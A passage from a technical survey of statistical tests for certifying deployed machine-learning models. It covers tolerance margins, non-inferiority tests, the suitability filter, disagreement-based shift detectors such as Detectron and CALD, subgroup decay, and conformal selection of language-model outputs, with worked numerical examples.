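ignoring logarithmic factors. The second term is the price of tolerance, and it disappears if a is zero. It remains no larger than the first term as long as a is at most 1/√k and at most b/k^(1/4). With a million categories and b at 10%, a can therefore be about 0.1% at no real extra cost. Raising a to 1% makes the second term ten times as large as the first. Real data rarely stay exactly the same, so a test that skips this cost may refuse to certify data that have changed only slightly.

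If P is also known only from a sample, even the least demanding certificate requires more data. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, show that for a fixed distance, the number of samples needed rises from order √k to order k^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million categories.

With continuous data, tolerating some shift also increases the amount of data needed. For smooth densities of a single variable, Kania and colleagues find that only tolerances up to order 1/√n avoid this increase. At their smoothness level of 1, halving the margin requires about 5.7 times as much data if the test has to certify only exact equality, and about 8 times as much if the tolerated shift is a fixed fraction of the margin.

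The sampling error of MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/√n however many categories there are, but this is because MMD measures something less demanding. With a kernel that equals 1 when two observations are in the same category and 0 otherwise, the MMD is 0.0005 for both of the shifts above. Any margin on this distance that allows the 0.05% shift therefore also allows the 25% shift.

### Choosing the distance and the margin

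The main objection to these tests is that their guarantee depends on D and θ, which are hard to justify. The margin is in units of D, and with MMD these units have no everyday meaning and depend on the kernel. If the mean of a standard normal variable rises by 0.3, the MMD is about 0.13 with a Gaussian kernel one standard deviation wide, but about 0.03 with one ten standard deviations wide. With a margin of 0.05, this shift would be unacceptable under the first kernel but acceptable under the second. Liu and Gandy set the kernel's width to the median distance between observations, a common choice, so the meaning of a given margin can change from one dataset to the next.

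They also propose choosing the margin θ based on the power that operators want. If the test should certify unchanged data at least 80% of the time, θ is the sum of the 95th and 80th percentiles of the sampling error. For the heights, with a known reference mean, this gives a margin of about 1 cm with 1,000 patients and 3.2 cm with 100.

This makes certificates easy to obtain, but it undoes one of the main benefits of reversing the null. A shortage of data makes certification harder when the margin is fixed, but this rule widens the margin instead, so an unchanged population passes just as often as it would with more data. The certificate is still valid for the wider margin, but "within 3.2 cm" may not be what the operators needed to know. Liu and Gandy acknowledge that margins chosen this way need a more intuitive interpretation. They add that in some fields, such as clinical trials, regulations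 may supply a suitable margin.

Regulators have had to settle many disputes about margins. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials that compared ximelagatran, a drug for preventing strokes, with the standard drug, warfarin. The developers of ximelagatran had set a margin of 2 percentage points for the rate of strokes and other clots, and both trials met it. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then judged the margin too generous. The agency refused to approve the drug, partly for this reason and partly over concerns about liver damage.

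The opposite happened with Afrezza, an inhaled insulin. Its developers tried and failed to show that it controlled blood sugar better than another treatment. They had not specified a margin for showing that it was no worse, but FDA reviewers applied the usual margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points on a standard measure of blood sugar. The confidence interval for the difference ended at 0.3, so the reviewers accepted that Afrezza was no worse.

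Campbell and Gustafson conclude that validity depends on whether the margin is independent of the data, not on when it is recorded. Choosing the margin in advance guarantees independence, and using an established standard can too, but neither ensures that the margin is sensible. They recommend that an independent party set it, because researchers have an incentive to choose a margin that their results will meet. Developers who certify their own models have the same incentive.

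European regulators have allowed researchers to claim a narrower range after seeing the results, but not a wider one. In one of their hypothetical examples, a trial must show that the relative absorption of a new drug formulation lies between 0.80 and 1.25. If the 90% confidence interval is 0.90 to 1.15, the researchers may claim this narrower range. If it is 0.75 to 1.20, they may not widen the limits to include it. Campbell and Gustafson remark that this policy seems to reward researchers for starting with the widest margin they can and shrinking it later.

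### Reporting a bound instead of a verdict

*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) argues that analysts should report the smallest margin the data support instead of testing against a fixed one. This margin is an upper confidence bound on the size of the effect. If the mean height of 1,000 patients differs from the reference mean by 0.3 cm, the bound is 0.3 + 0.52 = 0.82 cm. An operator who can tolerate a difference of 1 cm will accept this and one who can tolerate only 0.5 cm will not, so both can use the same result without agreeing on a margin.

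Liu and Gandy's test gives a similar bound for MMD. It issues a certificate at every margin above MMD(Qₙ, Pₘ) + η, so this sum is an upper bound on the true MMD, with about 95% confidence in large samples.

Koobs and Koning credit Westlake with effectively proposing this idea in the 1970s, before other statisticians recast the problem as a test with a fixed margin and drug regulators adopted that approach. Later authors treated the bound as a descriptive tool. Campbell and Gustafson, for example, say that reporting a confidence interval can avoid arguments over a margin chosen late, but that it lacks the formalism of a test.

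Another objection, from Ng (2003), is that if researchers claim equivalence at the narrowest margin their data allow, an identical second study would confirm the claim only about half the time. In the heights example, a second sample would support the bound of 0.82 cm only if its observed difference were also 0.3 cm or less.

Koobs and Koning reply that these objections apply to the claim that a second study will reach the same margin, which nobody needs to make. Their bound guarantees that the true effect is below the reported figure at least 95% of the time, and they consider this more useful for making decisions. If the loss from a decision never decreases as the effect grows, then with at least 95% probability the actual loss is no greater than it would be if the effect equaled the bound. This holds for any such decision, even one the operator chooses after seeing the data. They accept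 that a fixed-margin test is appropriate if the loss depends only on whether the effect exceeds one known threshold.

The analyst must still fix the confidence level in advance, because calculating bounds at many levels and then picking the most convenient would lose the guarantee. Koobs and Koning use e-values to allow the level to be chosen afterwards. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 if the null is true, so under the null it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. They calculate one for each possible margin, against the null that the effect is at least that large. The bound at level alpha is the smallest margin whose e-value reaches 1/alpha.

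The analyst can then choose alpha after seeing the whole curve of bounds. The guarantee becomes that, on average, the ratio of the true error probability to the chosen level is at most 1. Analysts can also combine studies by multiplying their e-values if the studies are independent, or averaging them if different analyses use the same data. Koobs and Koning derive optimal e-values for settings such as the z-test and the t-test, but not for kernel distances.

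Reporting a bound removes the need to agree on a margin before the analysis, but an automated monitor still needs a threshold for withdrawing the model. The argument about losses also assumes that a larger distance never means a smaller loss. This assumption can easily fail with MMD. The two shifts among a million categories had the same MMD, but one moved 500 times as much probability as the other. A bound on the model's loss of accuracy would be easier to use, since operators are more likely to know how many percentage points of accuracy they can accept losing.

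## Testing for loss of performance instead of change in the data

The size of a shift in the inputs is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. Suppose the correct answer for each input never changes, and let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. The model's error rate is P(M) on the reference data and Q(M) in deployment, so the loss of accuracy is

Q(M) − P(M).

Only probability that moves into or out of M affects this difference. A population could change almost completely without reducing the model's performance, as long as the probability of M stayed the same, while a much smaller shift could reduce performance severely if it moved probability into M.

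Accuracy can also fall sharply even when the inputs don't change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* calls this concept drift and gives new clinical guidelines as one possible cause. If doctors redefine a disease but keep seeing the same patients, M changes while the distribution of inputs does not, so no test on the inputs can detect the problem.

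Operators often monitor a model's inputs instead of its performance, because labels arrive late or not at all. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), the usual measures of change in the data correlate only weakly with loss of performance. A short delay in updating a single feature may harm performance much more than a fault that empties a whole group of columns.

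### What a perfect outlier detector would miss

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. They counted the system as safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed near the centre. Under many of the new settings, the system's movements were very unlikely under the training distribution but remained safely within these limits. A detector that shut the controller down whenever its inputs looked unfamiliar would often have done so while the system was safe.

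*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that was 93.7% accurate on photographs from CIFAR-10 and 80.4% accurate after the images were brightened by a factor of two. Suppose it receives 1,000 images of each kind, and a perfect outlier detector rejects exactly the brightened ones. The classifier makes 63 errors on the original images and 196 on the brightened ones, so the detector catches 76% of the errors. But the classifier would have got 804 of the 1,000 rejected images right.

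Guérin and colleagues ran this calculation for 54 combinations of classifier, reference data and outliers. They simulated the perfect detector by using the true labels for which images were outliers. In most cases, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, even when the outliers came from classes the classifier had never learned. It missed a larger share when the outliers were altered or adversarial versions of familiar images.

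They also compared six real detectors, first on finding outliers and then on finding the classifier's errors, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but had no similar lead at finding outliers. A detector chosen from the outlier benchmarks could therefore be the wrong one for catching errors.

A perfect outlier detector misses only errors on ordinary inputs, and the developers' evaluation already included errors of that kind. In the example, the classifier still has its original error rate of 6.3% on the images that the detector accepts. Guérin and colleagues' result is therefore a strong objection to using outlier detection to decide whether a particular prediction is safe, but a weaker objection to using it to decide whether the evaluation still applies. The bigger problem for deciding whether the evaluation still applies is that the detector rejects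 images the classifier would have got right.

### A null that tolerates some loss

Operators who have labelled deployment cases can test directly for a loss of accuracy. Dolin and colleagues propose this for clinical models in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Their null hypothesis is that performance has fallen by at most a tolerated amount, τ, and the alternative is that it has fallen by more. They accept the null hypothesis if the test does not reject it. They describe the test as particularly useful for "demonstrating sustained performance rather than merely detecting degradation".

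Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence of degradation, but failing to reject it does not demonstrate sustained performance. In the earlier classifier example, the error rate was 10% at evaluation, and the operators could tolerate a rise of up to five percentage points. With 100 labelled cases, the exact test of Dolin and colleagues' null hypothesis at the 5% level raises an alarm at 22 or more errors. If the true error rate has doubled to 20%, the test raises no alarm 65% of the time, or 91% of the time with only 20 cases. With one case, the test can never raise an alarm, so if failing to reject were enough to demonstrate sustained performance, every model would do so.

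The plain no-change test raised an alarm at only 16 errors in 100. A test that tolerates some loss requires more errors, so the absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that the model is acceptable. The reversed test, which passes the model only if it makes 8 errors or fewer, would pass a model with a 20% error rate about 0.1% of the time.

Dolin and colleagues' claim could be defended if the operators also planned for enough power. With about 620 labelled cases, the test would detect an error rate of 20% about 95% of the time. The absence of an alarm would then be good evidence that the error rate was below 20%, though not that it was below 15%. Dolin and colleagues want monitoring methods to have explicit guarantees on both kinds of error, but their decision rule accepts the null hypothesis whatever the sample size.

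They also propose verifying compliance by testing whether performance meets a fixed minimum standard. Here too the null hypothesis is that the model complies, so a hospital could pass the test by labelling too few cases to detect a failure. Swapping the null and alternative hypotheses would fix both tests.

### The suitability filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) puts unacceptable performance in the null hypothesis and tries to test it without deployment labels. The null is that accuracy on a user's data is lower than on the developer's test data by more than a margin, m. If the test rejects the null, the verdict is SUITABLE. Otherwise the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE, which could mean that the model is unsuitable or that there are too few data to tell.

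The filter estimates accuracy from the model's own outputs:

1. For each input, it calculates 12 signals that may indicate whether the prediction is correct. They include the highest softmax probability, the entropy of the probabilities and the gap between the two highest class scores.
2. A logistic regression turns the signals into an estimated probability that the prediction is correct. The developer fits this correctness estimator on labelled reference data that played no part in training or testing the model.
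3. The filter averages these probabilities over the test data and over the user's unlabelled data. If the estimator is well calibrated, each average approximates the model's accuracy on that dataset.
4. A one-sided Welch's t-test, which allows the two datasets to have different sizes and variances, compares the averages.

If p̄ is the average estimated probability, s² its sample variance and n the number of inputs, the test statistic is

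t = (p̄_user + m − p̄_test) / √(s²_user/n_user + s²_test/n_test),

with the sign chosen so that large values favour the model. In large samples, the verdict at the 5% level is SUITABLE if t is above about 1.65.

Suppose the estimated accuracy is 90% on the test data and 88% on the user's data, the margin is five percentage points, and the estimated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15 in both datasets. With 1,000 inputs in each dataset, t is 4.5 and the verdict is SUITABLE. With 100 inputs in each, t is 1.4 and the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE.

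### Calibration under the shift

The t-test compares estimated accuracies, but the operators care about true accuracy. The two can differ if the estimator is overconfident. Pouget and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the test uses a corrected margin,

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user,

where Δ is the amount by which the estimator overstates accuracy on each dataset.

In the example, suppose the estimator is right about the test data but overstates accuracy on the user's data by four points. The true accuracy there is 84%, a loss of six points, so the model is unsuitable. The corrected margin is one point, which makes t negative, so the filter correctly returns INCONCLUSIVE. Without the correction, it would wrongly return SUITABLE about 40% of the time with 100 inputs in each dataset and 99.8% of the time with 1,000. More data would make the false certificate more likely because it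 would reduce the random error in the estimate but not the four-point overstatement.

Calculating Δ_user requires labels from the user's data. Without them, the guarantee depends on the estimator staying calibrated under the shift that the filter is meant to assess. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that no method can ensure this without assumptions about how the two distributions differ. One such assumption is that the user's population is a subgroup of the reference population. Developers could then calibrate the estimator separately for many subgroups, but this would not help with inputs unlike anything in the reference data.

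The filter is also limited to covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and correct answers does not. If doctors redefine a disease but the patients stay the same, the signals keep the same distribution. Given enough data, the filter would then certify the model at any positive margin, however inaccurate the model had become.

Pouget and colleagues suggest that developers periodically label a small sample of the user's data to estimate Δ_user, but this estimate would be rough. With 100 labelled cases and a true accuracy of 84%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 3.7 percentage points, which is most of a five-point margin. The guarantee assumes the calibration errors are known, so it doesn't account for this uncertainty. Operators could also run a non-inferiority test directly on the labelled sample, which would have less power but would not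 depend on the estimator.

### What the filter's experiments found

The largest experiment used FMoW-WILDS, a set of satellite images from different years and regions, which a classifier sorts into 62 types of building and land use. Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 comparisons between test data and user data. They set the margin to zero, so a model counted as suitable only if its accuracy on the user's data was at least as high as on the test data. They did not correct the margin, because in practice developers may not have labels for the user's data.

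The filter never returned SUITABLE in the approximately 8,400 comparisons where accuracy was more than three percentage points lower on the user's data, although it occasionally did so for smaller losses. Its verdicts were less decisive when the model was suitable, and many were INCONCLUSIVE when accuracy was up to three points higher on the user's data. When accuracy was more than three points higher, the share of SUITABLE verdicts stayed above 80%, and it reached 100% above six points.

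These results are encouraging, but they come from far fewer than 29,000 independent tests. Pouget and colleagues divided the user data into 46 sets and reused each one with 210 combinations of reference data and with three versions of the classifier. If the correctness estimator happened to be well calibrated on these 46 sets, the filter would do well in nearly all comparisons. A shift that made the classifier confidently wrong could produce a very different result.

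The overall rate of false certificates on FMoW-WILDS was also below the nominal 5%, at 2.7% for user data from the original distribution and 1.8% for shifted data. However, these rates are averages over all unsuitable cases, including large losses that are easy to recognise. A 5% level is also supposed to hold for losses just beyond the margin, where false certificates are most likely.

Leest and colleagues show that a method for estimating performance without labels can produce large errors when its assumptions are wrong. Their model predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription, partly from how often they use the service. Recorded activity may fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because a database fault has replaced some customers' activity with zeros, even though their behaviour hasn't changed. The recorded data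 can look similar in both cases.

They tested two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of classification performance that ranges from 0 to 1. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled reference customers who resemble the current ones, which makes sense if behaviour has changed. Optimal transport pairs current customers with reference customers and reuses their labels, which makes sense if only the records have changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate and the error from assuming that performance hasn't changed.

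| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was correct, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption was wrong. When both things changed, neither method helped. Leest and colleagues propose recording faults in the data pipeline as they occur, then reproducing them on labelled reference data together with the change in population. This generally improved the estimates, but operators can reproduce only faults they have recorded.

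### Testing only for worse outlier scores

*Test for Non-Negligible Adverse Shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) introduces D-SOS, which tests only for changes in a harmful direction. Its null hypothesis is still that the new sample is acceptable, meaning not substantively worse than the reference sample. A sample is worse if it has more outliers, according to an outlier score the user chooses. The score can measure how unusual an input is, or it can be a proxy for performance, such as the model's uncertainty.

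D-SOS scores every input in both samples. It calculates each sample's contamination rate, the share of its inputs that score above a threshold, at many thresholds. It then combines the differences between the two samples' rates into one weighted statistic and raises an alarm if the new sample is significantly worse. An ordinary two-sample test could raise an alarm because the new sample had unusually few outliers, but D-SOS would not.

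Kamulete compares D-SOS to non-inferiority tests, but its null hypothesis runs the other way, so the absence of an alarm is no certificate.

The word "substantively" is also too strong for what D-SOS tests. D-SOS sets its alarm threshold from how the statistic varies when the two samples are exchangeable, which means that there has been no shift at all. The test has no margin to separate a substantive increase in outliers from a trivial one, so with enough data, any increase that raises the weighted statistic will trigger an alarm.

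Whether such an alarm indicates harm depends on the score. If the score measures only how unusual an input is, D-SOS would raise an alarm about the brightened photographs even if the classifier could still recognise them. A score based on the model's uncertainty is more relevant, but it can miss inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

### Tests based on disagreement

Another way to look for harm is to test whether the training data determine the model's answers on the new inputs. Detectron, a test introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022), trains a second classifier to match the original classifier on the training data but disagree with it as often as possible on a new batch. If the new inputs resemble the training data, it should be hard to disagree on them without also making mistakes on the training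 data. If disagreeing is easy, the training data do little to determine the right answers on the new inputs, and the original classifier may be wrong.

The second classifier minimises the usual loss on the labelled training data plus a small weight times a disagreement loss on the batch. The disagreement loss is lowest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over every class except the one the original model chose. For a batch of n inputs, the weight is 1/(n + 1), because disagreeing on the entire batch should count for less than getting one more training example right. With 50 inputs, all 50 disagreements together count for 50/51 of a training example.

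Detectron then removes the inputs on which the two classifiers disagree and trains another classifier to disagree on the rest, up to five times. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one of the new classifiers disagreed with the original. Detectron repeats the procedure on 100 batches of held-out reference data to estimate the normal range of rates. It raises an alarm if the rate for the new batch is above the 95th percentile of the reference rates.

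A simpler version would train the classifiers on half of the batch and measure disagreement on the other half. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that this comparison can show that a shift has occurred, but splitting a small batch leaves too few inputs for good power. Detectron instead trains and measures on the same inputs, which is fair because it treats the reference batches the same way.

Ginsberg and colleagues' null hypothesis is that Q lies within the range of distributions to which the model generalises, so that the expected disagreement rate is no higher than on reference data. But the 100 calibration batches all come from P, so the 5% limit on the false alarm rate applies only if Q equals P. A harmless shift could make the disagreement rate more variable without raising its average, in which case the null hypothesis would still be true but the false alarm rate could exceed 5%.

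The table shows the share of 100 shifted batches that each method detected at a 5% false alarm rate. One method is a version of Detectron that measures how uncertain the classifiers' averaged prediction is instead of counting their disagreements. The other runs separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on class probabilities, the method that worked best in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10. The tissue slides come from different hospitals, and the heart disease records from different health systems.

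| Shifted data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| Tissue slides | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| Heart disease records | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 13% | 22% | 46% |

The improvement is large, especially for the photographs, where the change in the inputs is subtle but accuracy falls. Detectron still missed 65% of the shifted batches of ten photographs. All three shifts reduced accuracy, so the results show that Detectron is sensitive to harmful shifts, but they don't show whether it ignores harmless ones.

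Training also has to stop at the right time. Ginsberg and colleagues found that if it goes on too long, the new classifiers learn to disagree on every input in both shifted and reference batches, and the difference between the batches disappears. They add that Detectron may miss harmful shifts if the original model comes from a model class poorly suited to the task.

### Disagreement in tabular foundation models

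A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a model for tables of data that takes a labelled training set as part of its input and classifies new rows without retraining. TabPFN and TabICL are two leading examples. Detectron doesn't suit them because training further copies of such a model takes too much compute. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) developed an alternative called CALD in *When to Trust a PFN*. CALD briefly adjusts only the decoder, the last part of the network.

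CALD keeps a small set of labelled reference rows, called the anchor. It trains the decoder for 50 steps to classify the anchor correctly while disagreeing with the network's original predictions on a new batch. If the batch resembles the reference data, these two goals conflict and the loss on the anchor stays high, but if the batch is far from the reference data, the decoder can change its predictions on the batch without affecting those on the anchor, so the anchor loss falls. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the final anchor loss is unusually low compared with the losses for K batches of reference data.

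The test's null hypothesis is that the batch comes from P, so it does not involve harm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at most alpha + 1/(K + 1), where alpha is the significance level and K is the number of calibration batches. With a 5% level and their 50 batches, the limit is about 7%. This limit does not apply to their main results, because they chose the learning rate for each dataset using examples of the shifted data. With a fixed learning rate, average detection was similar and false alarms stayed close to the limit.

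They tested CALD on seven harmful shifts, which reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven that they classed as benign. The comparison below averages their published rates over each group for CALD and some of the 15 other methods they tried.

| Monitor | Harmful shifts: alarm raised | Benign shifts: no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
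| Highest softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

CALD with TabICL has the best balance of these, but it is only modestly better than the highest softmax probability, one of the simplest scores. It also raises an alarm for 43% of batches with benign shifts. On hospital readmission data, CALD raised an alarm at least 92% of the time with either network, even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points after the shift.

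Nguyen and colleagues explain why some alarms of this kind are unavoidable. The loss of accuracy is Q(M) − P(M), where M is the set of inputs the model gets wrong, but the anchor loss can respond to changes anywhere, including among inputs the model gets right. A monitor that uses only the features cannot identify M, so it cannot track harm perfectly. In a simulation, CALD rarely raised an alarm about a small harmless shift but did raise alarms about larger harmless shifts.

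The 4.8-point boundary between harmful and benign shifts is also debatable, because it comes from a statistical bound that depends on the sample size, not from how much loss an operator could accept. Accuracy on a bank's marketing data fell by 4.4 points, so the alarms that CALD raised in at least 98% of batches count as false, but they would be correct for an operator who can tolerate a loss of only three points.

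### Losses hidden by the average

All these tests concern a whole batch or population, so the average can hide a serious loss in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. If the whole two-point loss came from a group that makes up 10% of patients, accuracy in that group would have fallen by 20 points. Given enough data, the model would still pass a non-inferiority test of overall accuracy with a five-point margin, and that result would be correct because overall accuracy fell by only two points.

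Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for a change in the joint distribution of patients' features and whether the model's prediction was correct. This can reveal a loss of accuracy for some kinds of patients even when overall accuracy is stable. However, the null hypothesis is that the joint distribution has not changed. A different mix of patients makes it false even if the model is as accurate as before for every kind of patient, so the test can raise alarms over harmless shifts, just as a test on the inputs can.

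Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, tests for harm to subgroups more directly. Its null hypothesis is that no subgroup above a minimum size has lost more than a tolerated amount of performance. SHIFT tests separately for losses due to a change in the inputs and those due to a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Rejecting the null means that at least one subgroup has suffered a loss worth investigating. Failing to reject it does not show that every subgroup is safe, and a test is most likely to lack power in small subgroups.

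If SHIFT finds a harmed subgroup, it looks for the variables responsible. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that a shift in that variable adequately explains the losses, and SHIFT lists the variable as a possible explanation unless the test rejects this hypothesis. With little data, the test can rule out few candidates, so SHIFT will list many poor explanations. Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to check the list for the true causes.

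To certify that every subgroup is acceptable, operators would have to reverse the null hypothesis for each one. If they issue a certificate only when every subgroup passes its own test at the 5% level, they need no correction for multiple testing, for the same reason as with two one-sided tests. But requiring every subgroup to pass lowers the power. In the classifier example, a healthy model passed the reversed test 32% of the time with 100 labelled cases. With ten separate subgroups of 100 cases each, a model that was healthy in all of them would pass all ten tests only about 0.001% of the time. Even with 470 cases in each subgroup, or 4,700 in total, it would pass all ten less than 60% of the time.

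## Certifying single inputs and outputs

Even a subgroup that passes its own test can contain individual cases that the model gets badly wrong. To certify a single case, operators must presume that it is bad and look for evidence that it is not. A bad case may be an input from outside P or an output that fails some standard, such as a wrong answer.

The test needs labelled examples of bad cases. Suppose a language model has answered 99 questions and people have marked 20 of the answers wrong. A score estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. For a new answer, the null hypothesis is that it is wrong, and the p-value is

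p = (1 + number of the 20 wrong answers that score at least as high) / (20 + 1).

This is the ordinary conformal p-value with bad examples in place of reference data. If the new answer is wrong and exchangeable with the 20 wrong answers, the probability that its p-value is 5% or less is at most 5%. A test at the 5% level certifies an answer that outscores all 20, since its p-value is 4.8%, but not one that outscores only 19, since its p-value is 9.5%.

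As with the ordinary test, the minimum at this level is 19 examples. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would have to answer about 1,900 questions to produce 19 wrong answers, so calibrating an accurate model takes many questions. Bad inputs are even harder to obtain, because reference data usually include some wrong answers but by definition include no inputs from outside P.

### Two limits on accepted bad cases

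The 5% level limits the share of wrong answers that the test accepts. Operators may care more about the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which also depends on how common wrong answers are. Suppose a test accepts 5% of wrong answers and 60% of correct ones:

| Wrong answers among 1,000 | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
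| 200 | 10 | 480 | 2% |
| 800 | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| 980 | 49 | 12 | 80% |

A limit on the share of accepted answers that are wrong can be just as misleading. If 99% of a model's answers are correct, operators can stay well within a 5% limit while accepting every wrong answer. This limit suits operators who care about the average quality of what they accept. If a single bad output could be disastrous, the chance that a bad output is accepted matters more.

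*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends the choice to harm that varies in degree, from 0 to 1. Its marginal deployment risk is the expected harm per case, counting rejected cases as harmless. Its selective deployment risk is the expected average harm among accepted cases. In the bottom row of the table, accepted wrong answers make up 4.9% of all cases, so a 5% limit on the marginal risk would allow them. Bai and Jin recommend the marginal risk for operators with a fixed limit on total harm, and the selective risk for those who want to accept only low-risk cases.

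To limit the marginal risk, the method calculates a statistic E for each case such that the average of E × L is at most 1, where L is the unknown harm. It accepts a case only if E is at least 1/alpha. The harm from an accepted case is then at most alpha × E × L, so the average harm is at most alpha.

### Conformal selection

When the null hypothesis is that a case is bad, a false discovery is a bad case that the procedure accepts. The false discovery rate is the expected share of bad cases among those accepted. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows how to limit this rate when choosing job applicants or drug compounds for further investigation. Their null hypothesis is that a candidate's unknown outcome is at or below a threshold. The same method works for the language model's answers, with the null hypothesis that an answer is wrong.

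Suppose ten new answers arrive, and the operators want at most 10% of the accepted answers to be wrong on average. They proceed as follows:

1. Score the 99 labelled answers and the ten new ones.
2. For each new answer, count the wrong labelled answers that score at least as high, add 1 and divide by 100. The denominator now includes the correct answers.
3. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at the 10% level and accept the answers it selects.

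| New answer, by score | Wrong labelled answers scoring at least as high | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 4 | 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 2 | 3% | 5% |
| 6 | 4 | 5% | 6% |
| 7 | 7 | 8% | 7% |
| 8 | 9 | 10% | 8% |
| 9 | 12 | 13% | 9% |
| 10 | 18 | 19% | 10% |

The sixth answer is the last whose p-value is within its threshold, so the operators accept the first six.

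The limit follows from ranking a new answer together with the 99 labelled ones, with the wrong answers first, from highest score to lowest, and the correct answers after them. If the 100 answers are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any place. If it is wrong, its p-value is its place divided by 100. The probability that it is wrong *and* has a p-value of t or less is therefore at most t.

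Suppose the procedure always accepted R of m new answers. Each answer would be both wrong and accepted with probability at most alpha × R/m, and each wrong answer accepted would add 1/R to the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The expected share would therefore be at most m × (alpha × R/m) × (1/R) = alpha. R actually depends on the data, but Jin and Candès prove that the expected share is still at most alpha.

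Accepting answers whose p-value is at or below a chosen level does not limit the share of wrong answers accepted to that level. At a level of 5%, a new answer is accepted if at most four of the 20 wrong labelled answers score at least as high. A new wrong answer has a 5/21, or 24%, chance of being accepted.

The false discovery rate also treats a batch with no accepted answers as having no errors. A procedure could meet the 10% limit by accepting nothing in nine batches out of ten and only wrong answers in the tenth. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes an alternative called COIN, which limits, with high probability instead of on average, the error rate among accepted answers.

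Guarantees that hold on average over all cases can fail badly for the accepted ones. Jin and Candès screened molecules for activity against HIV, which only 3% had, using prediction sets that contained the correct label about 90% of the time. They selected the molecules whose set contained only "active", but about 80% of these were inactive. Most molecules had the set "active or inactive", which is always correct, so the errors were concentrated among the few that looked promising.

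### Conformal Alignment

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies conformal selection to the outputs of language models and other large models. "Alignment" here means any desired property of an output, such as agreement with an expert. The null hypothesis is that an output's alignment score is at or below a threshold. Calculating the score requires a reference answer, so operators train a predictor of the score on some of the labelled outputs and calibrate it on the rest.

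Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with two older 13-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2-13B-chat and OPT-13B. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. By this measure, about 25% of LLaMA's answers and 50% of OPT's were wrong. With a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, the method accepted half of LLaMA's correct answers, or about 40% of all its answers. It accepted almost none of OPT's.

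They compared this with a rule that asked the model how likely its answer was to be correct and accepted answers above 95%. The models were overconfident, so this rule exceeded the 5% limit, and it also accepted fewer correct answers. The overlap in wording among 20 answers to the same question was a better sign of correctness.

A few hundred labelled answers were enough for fairly high power. With 500, the main set-up used 350 to train and tune the predictor and 150 to calibrate it. For a batch of 500 new questions and a 5% limit, the procedure could then accept only zero answers or at least 67.

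Gui and colleagues also tested the method on computer-written reports of chest X-rays. A report passed if it agreed with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings, which a program extracted from both. A report could therefore be wrong about two findings, however serious, and still count as good. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the program's results can differ from a human's judgement. The guarantee covers only the criterion that the operators can label.

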